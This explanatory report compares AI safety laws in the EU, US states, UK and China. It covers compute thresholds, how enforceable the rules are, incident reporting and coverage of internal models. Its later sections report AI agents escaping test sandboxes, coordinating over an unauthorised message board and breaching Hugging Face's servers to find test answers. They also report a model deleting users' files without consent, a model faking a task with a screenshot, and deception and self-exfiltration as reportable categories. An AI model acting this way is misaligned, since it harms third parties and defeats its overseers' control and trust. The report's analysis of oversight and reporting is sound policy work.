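# Detailed AI safety rules in the EU, the US, the UK and China, and whether agencies can apply them

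## What makes an AI safety rule specific enough to enforce

AI safety rules are the laws, technical standards and voluntary codes by which governments try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Some govern particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Others govern the companies that train the largest general-purpose models, and address dangers such as help in building a biological weapon, a major cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The European Union, China and three US states have enacted binding rules that reach these companies. The United Kingdom relies mostly on older laws and the companies' cooperation.

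The rules vary widely in how much they leave to judgement. Suppose one law requires a developer to use "appropriate" safeguards, and another requires it to file a particular form within three days of an accident. Two inspectors can easily disagree about whether the same safeguards are appropriate, and the developer will have its own expert who thinks they are. The filing duty is easier to enforce because the agency only has to check whether the form arrived on time, but filing on time doesn't prove that the developer's models are safe.

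### The parts of an enforceable rule

To fine a company, an agency has to show that a rule covered the company, that something triggered a duty, and that the company failed to meet it. The agency also needs a way to measure the failure, records to prove it, and someone with the power to inspect the company. If the drafters leave any of these unspecified, whoever later applies the rule, often a court, has to specify it.

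The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, contains duties of both kinds. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model above a set amount of computing power, and puts extra duties on "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. By catastrophic risk it means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Here is the duty to report accidents beside the duty to reduce that risk:

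| Part of the rule | Reporting a critical safety incident | Reducing catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
| Trigger | Facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred | The developer's own assessment of its models |
| Required act | A report with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description | Publishing a safety framework and complying with it |
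| Measure | 72 hours | Thresholds that the developer defines |
| Failure | A missing or late report | A departure from the developer's own framework |
| Evidence | The report itself | The framework, and an audit report that the developer keeps until five years after the model's deployment ends |
| Who checks | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | A yearly independent auditor, then the attorney general |

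The reporting duty is nearly complete, and an inspector can check most of it from a time stamp. But inspectors who agree on the 72-hour limit could still disagree about when the developer's staff knew enough to form a reasonable belief. Every frontier developer must report, but the Act's civil penalty for not reporting (up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones) applies only to large developers.

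For the duty to reduce risk, the Illinois General Assembly lets each large developer decide in its own framework how dangerous a model may be and which safeguards it needs. The attorney general can then sue a developer that departs from its framework. Exact promises are easier to enforce than loose ones, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to write loosely. Publication discourages this, since journalists, customers and rivals can see which developers have promised little. The yearly audit may also help, although the Act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any.

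The Act's most exact duty is to file a disclosure statement. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement, and the agency can charge $1,000 for each day without one. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and three contacts. A clerk could check these details quickly, but they include no information about the model.

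### Precise rules and valid tests

A rule is precise if two competent inspectors with the same facts would reach the same finding. A test is valid if its result tracks the risk the regulator cares about, so that passing is evidence of safety. A regulator can easily have a precise rule without a valid test, or the reverse.

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) gives the hypothetical example of a rule that bars anyone whose surname ends in a vowel from working as a pilot. All inspectors would apply it identically, but it would not protect passengers. A more realistic example, from *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025), is a ban on racial variables in AI systems. An inspector could confirm that a model doesn't use racial variables, but the model could still discriminate through postcodes, which can correlate with race.

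The reverse case is a rule that bars from flying anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". It covers exactly the right thing, but two doctors who examined the same pilot might well disagree. A ban on releasing any AI model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe has the same strength and weakness. Such disagreement limits how valid the rule can be in practice, because if two inspectors reach opposite findings about one model, at least one of them is wrong. Even if the findings match the risk on average across many inspectors, they may be unreliable in the one case that comes to court.

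Diver separated three qualities of a rule. A rule is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that its readers share, which is what "precise" means above. It is congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted, which is close to validity. It is accessible if people can apply it without too much effort. Diver also sketched an experiment to measure these qualities, in which a sample of the rule's readers would judge a set of hypothetical cases. The experimenter would record how often the readers agreed with one another (transparency), how often they agreed with the rulemaker's intended answers (congruence), and how much time they spent (accessibility). Diver thought such measures were "at best only expensive proxies". For AI rules, the transparency measure might be worth the money, since an agency could give the same company file to ten inspectors before it issued a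 rule and count how many reached the same finding.

Improving a rule on one of the three qualities tends to weaken it on another, as Diver showed with rules for retiring airline pilots. A ban on flying after the sixtieth birthday is perfectly clear, but it grounds many fit pilots and lets some unfit younger ones keep flying. A rule based on "unreasonable risk" fits the purpose but leaves room for dispute. A long set of tables combining age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors might be both clear and accurate, but it would be laborious to use. Adding exemptions to the age limit does not help much. An exemption for the "reasonably healthy" makes the rule vague again, and one for anyone who can run five miles in 40 minutes is exact but has little to do with flying.

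A requirement is technically sound if it is precise, valid, and achievable with present methods. The last condition excludes, for example, a requirement to prove mathematically that no prompt will ever get instructions for a nerve agent out of a model. Inspectors could agree on whether the proof held, and it would be excellent evidence about that one danger, but no developer has such a proof for a large language model.

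### How firms pass tests without being safe

A performance standard is the obvious way to make a rule precise while leaving engineers free to choose their methods. The regulator sets the required result, such as a limit on a car's emissions, and the company decides how to achieve it. Coglianese (2017) argued in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that regulators trust this approach too readily. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) summarises the argument and gives the cases.

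Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Makers of medicines and household chemicals, by contrast, obeyed their rule and fitted caps that met a child-resistance standard. But adults also found the caps hard to open, and many left them off, which raised the risk of poisoning. Car makers also met an air-bag standard that relied on crash dummies the size of an average man, but the bags endangered children and smaller adults.

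The cap and air bag cases are more relevant to AI than the fraud because nobody cheated in them. The products passed precise tests, but the regulators had measured something too narrow. A rule that required a model to refuse a fixed list of dangerous requests would carry the same risk. A developer could comply fully by training the model on the list, and regulators would learn little about how it responds to requests phrased differently.

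### The case for leaving rules vague

Legal scholars call an exact command a rule and an open-ended one a standard. For example, a speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time somebody has to interpret it, so a rule saves work overall when the same situation comes up often.

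By that reasoning, frontier AI seems better suited to standards, since only a few companies train the largest models and each new model differs from the last. But waiting for a court to define "reasonable" safeguards is a serious drawback when the harm is a catastrophe, because a ruling two years later can protect only future potential victims. Kaplow's argument also supports different approaches for different duties. The information needed in an accident report hardly changes from one model to the next, so a legislature can specify it once.

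Diver adds some reasons why reporting duties tend to be exact and safety duties vague. Offences that are easy to conceal call for clear rules, and an accident inside a laboratory is easy to conceal. Licensing decisions are harder to reduce to a formula because they require forecasting future conduct, and a judgement that a model is safe to release is also a forecast. Members of a large legislature with divergent values also find it easier to agree on a vague phrase than on a number.

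Coglianese and Crum make the strongest recent argument for flexibility. They argue that AI models differ so much in design and use, and change so fast, that a regulator cannot know in advance which designs or test results to prescribe. They prefer an approach that Coglianese and Lazer had earlier described in *Management-Based Regulation*, using examples from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Under this approach, the law requires a firm to plan for the public goal but gives it some freedom in how to meet it. The Illinois safety framework is a duty of this type. Coglianese and Crum make an exception for narrow products, such as a braking system that uses AI, which can take the same test as any other brake. No such single test exists for a model that people use for coding, medical questions and chemistry homework.

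In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments start mostly with high-level principles and make the requirements more specific over time. They also recommend that governments have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They say their advice assumes, among other things, that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge what companies do. They accept that relying more on rules may be better if these assumptions fail.

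The argument depends heavily on the last assumption. Judging whether a safeguard satisfies a principle takes more skill than checking it against a list, so an agency short of experts will find principles hardest to enforce in the same years when Schuett and colleagues would rely on them. Their argument is persuasive for safeguards and limits on risk, where a number chosen today could be wrong within a year. But it gives little support to vague requirements about who must report, to whom and by when, and they say that governments could already write some requirements as rules.

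### The rules and their legal force in December 2026

In the table, "binding" means the law itself imposes the duty. A "voluntary" instrument applies only if a company agrees to it. "Recommended" is the Chinese label for national standards that companies need not follow unless another rule requires it. These standards carry the code GB/T, and mandatory ones carry GB.

| Instrument | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
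|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | In force since August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them in August 2026. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Available since July 2025. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. |
| California SB 53 | Binding | In effect since January 2026 |
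| New York RAISE Act | Binding | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| US federal action | Mostly voluntary | No statute on the safety of frontier models; government testing before release is formally voluntary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Tests models with developers' agreement; no statutory powers |
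| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | Binding | In force since August 2023 |
| China's labelling measures and standard GB 45438 | Binding | In force since September 2025 |
| China's generative AI security standard GB/T 45654 | Recommended | In effect since November 2025 |

The UK has no general AI statute, so its regulators have no general rule to enforce on the safety of the most advanced AI. The data protection, medicines and communications regulators apply existing law within their own fields. The AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does technical work on the most capable models, but it cannot demand access to them or fine a company that refuses.

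Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the three American state laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country. Whether the laws last depends on politics. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has fought each federal move against those laws since then and argues that no president or agency can erase them, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported at the end of November.

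Congress could override the state laws. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, described a June 2026 House proposal to do so for three years, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but consider a federal standard possible.

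In Illinois, if the state's emergency management agency finds that a federal law, regulation or guidance document has equivalent or stricter requirements on incident reports and audits, a developer may declare that it will follow the federal text instead. A developer that then fails to meet the federal requirements violates the Illinois Act.

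## Which models and activities the rules cover

In the EU and the American states, whether a rule covers a company and its model depends mostly on how much arithmetic went into training the model. Developers count it in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication.

### The compute thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act then classes the model as having systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10^23 operations. A model above this threshold normally counts as general-purpose if it generates language,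 or makes images or video from text, and its provider has lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The guidelines explain how the Commission will apply the Act but do not bind companies.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold at 10^26, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. New York uses the same number, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Like Illinois, both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California counts affiliates' revenue too, so a rich company cannot avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary that has no revenue. A developer below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a safety framework.

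The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works backwards to correct the model's errors. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The table compares this model with two larger ones trained on the same number of tokens.

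| Parameters | Estimated compute | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose model, no presumption of systemic risk | Not covered |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not covered |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier model; full duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of theirs on each token, so the total parameter count would give too high a figure.

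An inspector can check the estimate against the hardware used. The Commission's other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Using the Commission's figures for the H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, of which the chip achieves half), training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 10,000 chips about twelve weeks. A developer that reported a tenth of the true total would have trouble reconciling that figure with its cloud bills.

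### What goes into the count

Developers now do a lot of training after the first large run. California counts the computing power used for all of it, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) and any other material modification. New York also counts later training. A model can therefore pass either state's threshold months after its release. The EU total is cumulative too, and the Commission expects providers to monitor it throughout the model's life.

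The Commission's annex is more detailed than the state laws. A provider must count the computing used to generate private synthetic data (training material written by a model), including samples it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. This can add a lot to the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating ten for each one kept takes about 20, while training a model of the same size on the one kept takes about six. Providers may leave out the computing used for publicly accessible synthetic data, safety tests, failed experiments and training separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning.

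A provider reports its total to two significant figures, but the estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's own best judgement. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could therefore be on either side of the EU threshold. Outside that range, two inspectors with the same logs should nearly always agree on which side a model falls.

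The rules are harder to apply to companies that modify someone else's model. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is more than a third of the original training compute, which the Commission's *General FAQ* says it expects modifications to reach only in exceptional cases. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A company could use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to modify it, which exceeds the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, and still stay below the one-third threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original total, the Commission substitutes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

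California's wording is less clear. The compute count for a frontier model includes the original training run, but a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount. If a start-up lightly fine-tunes a rival's open model that already exceeds 10^26 operations, the result is a frontier model, but the start-up itself has used hardly any compute. The definition of a frontier developer seems to exclude the start-up, though a court could decide otherwise.

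### Whether compute tracks risk

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It chose the measure because one number reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, and because providers can estimate it fairly easily. Providers can also estimate it in advance, so they may learn before training starts that a model will cross the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this. A capability test cannot be run that early because there is no model to test.

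Compute is a much weaker guide to danger. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. A threshold also counts an operation of reinforcement learning the same as an operation of training on web pages, although reinforcement learning may add more to a skill such as hacking.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is a bigger gap. For example, a 20-billion-parameter model might train on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them written by the 400-billion-parameter model above. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations and generating the large model's tokens takes 0.8 × 10^24, for a total of 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU threshold. The Commission does not require the provider to add the compute that trained the large model, though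 much of the small one's ability may come from it. But if the same company made both, the guidelines treat whatever it develops downstream of its large training run as the same model, and they mention distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models. One inspector could conclude that the small model shares the large one's systemic-risk status, and another that it is a separate model far below the threshold.

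Neither the EU nor the states count the computing a model uses when it answers, although many models solve harder problems if they can reason for longer first. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to consider this computing when they assess risk, but that helps only with models that are already covered.

The threshold can also catch too many models. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned of this in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote the chapter for about five to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 within a few years. The AI Office would have to supervise all of them with the same staff, even though some would not be at the frontier.

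*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to spare local firms, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission can change the number without a new law. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The classification already has practical effects, since providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, according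 to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Replies and alternatives

Defenders of the threshold can answer that it is only a first filter and that the AI Act has ways to correct errors in both directions. A provider whose model is above the threshold may use actual or forecast benchmark scores to argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none.

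The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include the model's capabilities, its number of registered users and its reach among businesses. The rules could therefore cover the distilled model from the earlier example.

These corrections make the classification more valid but less precise. The Commission says that the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" will change as models improve. Two inspectors who agree on a model's compute could still disagree about whether it is among the most advanced.

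The chairs asked the Commission to update the compute threshold, set up a rapid way for providers to contest the presumption, and explore thresholds based on capabilities. Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would match the American states and exempt the 400-billion-parameter model, but it would not address distillation and would also become outdated. Capability scores come closer to measuring danger, but they require a trained model and agreed tests, and a developer that wants a low score has little reason to elicit its model's full capabilities.

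Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts and shows which companies can afford a compliance department, but it has little to do with what a model can do. A laboratory with billions from investors and no sales could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations, and California would not require it to have a safety framework. The California Legislature acknowledged in the same bill that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that it may then need further legislation. User numbers are a better guide to harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but a poor guide to the risk of weapons or cyberattacks, where a single capable user may be enough.

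Compute therefore works best as an early sign of which developers an agency should examine. Which of them owe the full set of duties should then depend on their models' capabilities. The EU's rules work roughly this way, although deciding who owes the full set still requires judgement.

### China's trigger

China's Interim Measures for generative AI cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, with no compute threshold. A provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service has "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Chinese regulators have used this phrase since 2018 for services such as forums, chat groups and live streaming, and for any others that let the public express opinions or can rouse people to act.

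The trigger depends on the service rather than the model. A public chatbot built on a 7-billion-parameter model can fall under it, while a model a hundred times as large does not if a company uses it only among its own staff, because the Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This makes sense for rules about what citizens read, but it gives a regulator little information about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The wording is also far less exact than a compute threshold. A general chatbot clearly qualifies and a spreadsheet assistant probably doesn't, but officials could reasonably disagree about a tutoring app.

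### When the duties begin

The AI Act's rules are triggered mainly by placing a model on the market, which happens when a provider first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the provider charges for it. The provider can supply the model as a download, an app or a connection for other companies' software. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A further exemption covers research, testing and development before release, and another covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research.

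The rules are harder to apply to a model that stays inside the company. In the Commission's view, internal use counts as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that answers a bank's loan applications would qualify. But if a developer's engineers use an unreleased model to write the code for its next chatbot, inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether the model is essential to that product.

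*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act broadly covers models used inside the companies that develop them. To be useful there, a model usually needs tools, permissions and other software, which together make it an AI system. The Act applies when a provider puts a system into service, including for its own use in the EU. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, adds that a provider's own model counts as placed on the market once it is part of such a system. Pistillo would exempt models built solely for scientific research, but not those used to develop products.

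However, the article on the Act's scope mentions "putting into service" only for systems, and a recital cannot override an article. The argument also requires use in the EU, which may be hard to show if all the engineers work in California. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, sees a structural gap in rules that apply only once a model is released. It argues that early legislators pictured a finished product, whereas developers keep retraining existing models, which can do harm before release. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. Whether the rules cover such models became an urgent question in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model took part in a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face.

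Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and the Commission dates that lifecycle from the start of the large training run. They must also complete a full risk assessment before release. A developer that plans to release a model must therefore do much of the work early. It is uncertain whether the duties ever begin if the developer never intends to release the model, and only the developer knows what it intends.

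The state laws depend less on whether a model is released. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to pass the threshold. It must publish a report on the model only when it deploys it, meaning when it makes the model available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. But a large developer's framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks. New York also requires such summaries. Both New York and Illinois require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops a frontier model.

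These provisions establish whether the rules cover internal use, but not how much care developers must take with it. In California, a large developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The Legislature did not define "extensively", so a developer that gives an unreleased model to 50 engineers can argue that the review is not yet due.

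## What counts as a reportable incident

Developers covered by these rules must report certain accidents. During 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) repeatedly got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Most of these events did little measurable harm, and lawyers disagree about whether the developers had to report them.

### The definitions side by side

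The AI Act uses the term "serious incident", while California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "critical safety incident". Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice accept a longer list of incidents than the Act's. China grades incidents under its cybersecurity rules, which cover AI services along with other networks.

| Element | AI Act | Code of Practice | California, New York, Illinois | China's cybersecurity measures |
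|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Death, or serious harm to health | Same as the Act | Only if it follows from theft of or tampering with a model, loss of control, or a catastrophe | No separate threshold for AI |
| Infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Same as the Act | Only as part of a catastrophe | Graded by length of outage |
| Property and money | Serious harm to property or the environment | Same as the Act | More than $1 billion of damage in one incident | Direct losses of 5 million yuan or more |
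| Rights and personal data | Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Same as the Act | Not covered | Personal data of a million people or more |
| Cybersecurity breach | Only if it leads to a harm listed above | Serious breaches, including theft of the model | Only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe | Covered once it reaches a threshold |
| Deception by the model | Only if it leads to a harm listed above | Only if it leads to an event listed above | Covered without harm, under narrow conditions | Not covered |

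The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems report these incidents to national authorities. Article 55 uses the same term for models with systemic risk, whose providers report to the AI Office. Because the definition mentions systems and not models, a lawyer could argue that a model alone cannot have a serious incident. That argument is weak for agents, because their tools and permissions make them systems.

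Damage to health, infrastructure or property must be "serious" to count, but the Act gives no figures. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). For property, the draft's factors include how significant the damaged property is and how permanent the damage is, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). For the environment, the draft refers to existing EU directives, which presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. These factors are easier to apply to a burnt-out factory than to a stolen dataset, which the owner still has. The Commission also wrote the draft for high-risk systems, so it applies to frontier models only by analogy.

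The word "indirectly" means that harm caused through a human decision also counts. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. With AI agents, the chain of causes can be much longer. If an agent posts a stolen password online and a criminal uses it a month later to shut down a hospital, one inspector could blame the agent for the shutdown and another could blame only the criminal.

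The third kind of harm, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, is not qualified by the word "serious". EU data protection law imposes some of these obligations, so the definition, read literally, might cover a leak of one person's file. The draft guidance limits this category to significant interference with rights on a large scale.

The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches that involve the signatory's model. These include the theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough computers can use to run the model) and "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own weights to somewhere its developer doesn't control. The Commission's guidelines also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the guidelines aren't binding. A company that hasn't signed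 the Code can therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a breach that leads to none of the Act's four harms.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four categories in the American definition require actual harm. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, with the same high thresholds for casualties and damage as the rest of these laws. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. If spies copied a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would have no duty under this definition to tell the state.

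The fourth category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies only outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour, and only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". No harm has to occur, but an inspector and the developer have to agree on what counts as deception, what the evaluation was for and how much the risk has risen.

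China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since November 2025, have the most precise definition. Network operators must report an incident once it is "relatively major", for example because it leaked the personal data of at least a million people or caused direct losses of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000). A "major" incident starts at 10 million people or 20 million yuan, and a "particularly major" one at 100 million people or 100 million yuan. Two inspectors with the same financial accounts and list of leaked records should reach the same grade. But the grade measures damage already done, so an AI agent that broke out of its developer's test environment and stole a single file would fall below the thresholds for both leaked data and losses.

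The UK has no equivalent duty for AI models. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already warned that the lack of incident reporting left a dangerous gap in AI regulation, according to *AI incident reporting shortcomings leave regulatory safety hole*. UK developers must still report some personal data breaches to the data protection regulator, but there is no dedicated form for reporting a breach of an AI test environment.

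### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines a wider set of terms, and the European Commission says it wants its reporting rules to align with the OECD's work. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health or legal rights, infrastructure, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD uses "serious incident" for a narrower group of harms, similar to those in the AI Act.

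The OECD's definition covers small harms and damage a model does during development, before release. In July 2026 the OECD's online monitor of news stories logged complaints that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files and databases without their consent. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classed the event as an incident rather than a hazard because the harm had already happened. It might also be a serious incident under the AI Act, depending on whether lost data counts as property and how bad the loss was. A company that permanently lost its customer records would have a much stronger case than one that restored everything from a backup that afternoon.

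A near miss is an event that could have become a serious incident but was stopped by a safeguard or by luck. It is one type of hazard. Others are ongoing conditions, such as an unfixed vulnerability in a test environment that no model has found yet.

Much of the behaviour that worries safety researchers is milder still. Arnold and Llerena describe a case from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, in which a model was asked to update a web app and instead took a screenshot of a fake version of it. This harmed nobody and could hardly have led to a disaster, but it is evidence that the model will cheat when a task is hard. An agency that wants to learn about such behaviour can't rely on accident reports, because no accident has occurred.

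### Three cases from 2026

All three cases below involve agents run by OpenAI, which has signed the Code of Practice. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time.

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | July | Spring | May |
| What the agents did | Broke into a company's servers and took limited private data | Filled a dormant website with messages to one another | Used a public software registry; researchers allege an attempt to exploit a security flaw |
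| One of the AI Act's four harms | Disputed | None shown | None shown |
| The Code's cybersecurity breach | Met, if the Code covers the models involved | Doubtful, since anyone could edit the site | Disputed |
| The states' critical safety incident | Disputed | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| OECD term | Incident | Small incident or hazard | Hazard, if the researchers are right |
| Report to the AI Office | Filed | Accounts conflict | No formal report |

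Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of very hard problems, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents that were supposed to work separately, without internet access, found ways to reach the internet and pass messages to one another. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release.

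METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board over a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

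### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, but lawyers disagree on whether it had to. The first difficulty is whether the breach caused the kind of harm the Act covers. Nobody died, and the breach didn't irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. It may have breached fundamental-rights obligations if the private data concerned identifiable people, though a small leak would not be enough under the draft guidance. The intrusion also affected dozens of Hugging Face's servers, but the Act sets no monetary threshold for serious property damage. Fischer and Presta conclude that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the attack. The Code's longer list does, because a break-in by a signatory's own agents is a cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading.

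The second difficulty is that the main model was unreleased. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's paper for the German think tank Centre for European Policy (cep), argues that the breach probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. The Act exempts testing before release, and Küsters reads the reporting duty as applying to models on the market. Küsters considers this a structural gap, because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities happen before release.

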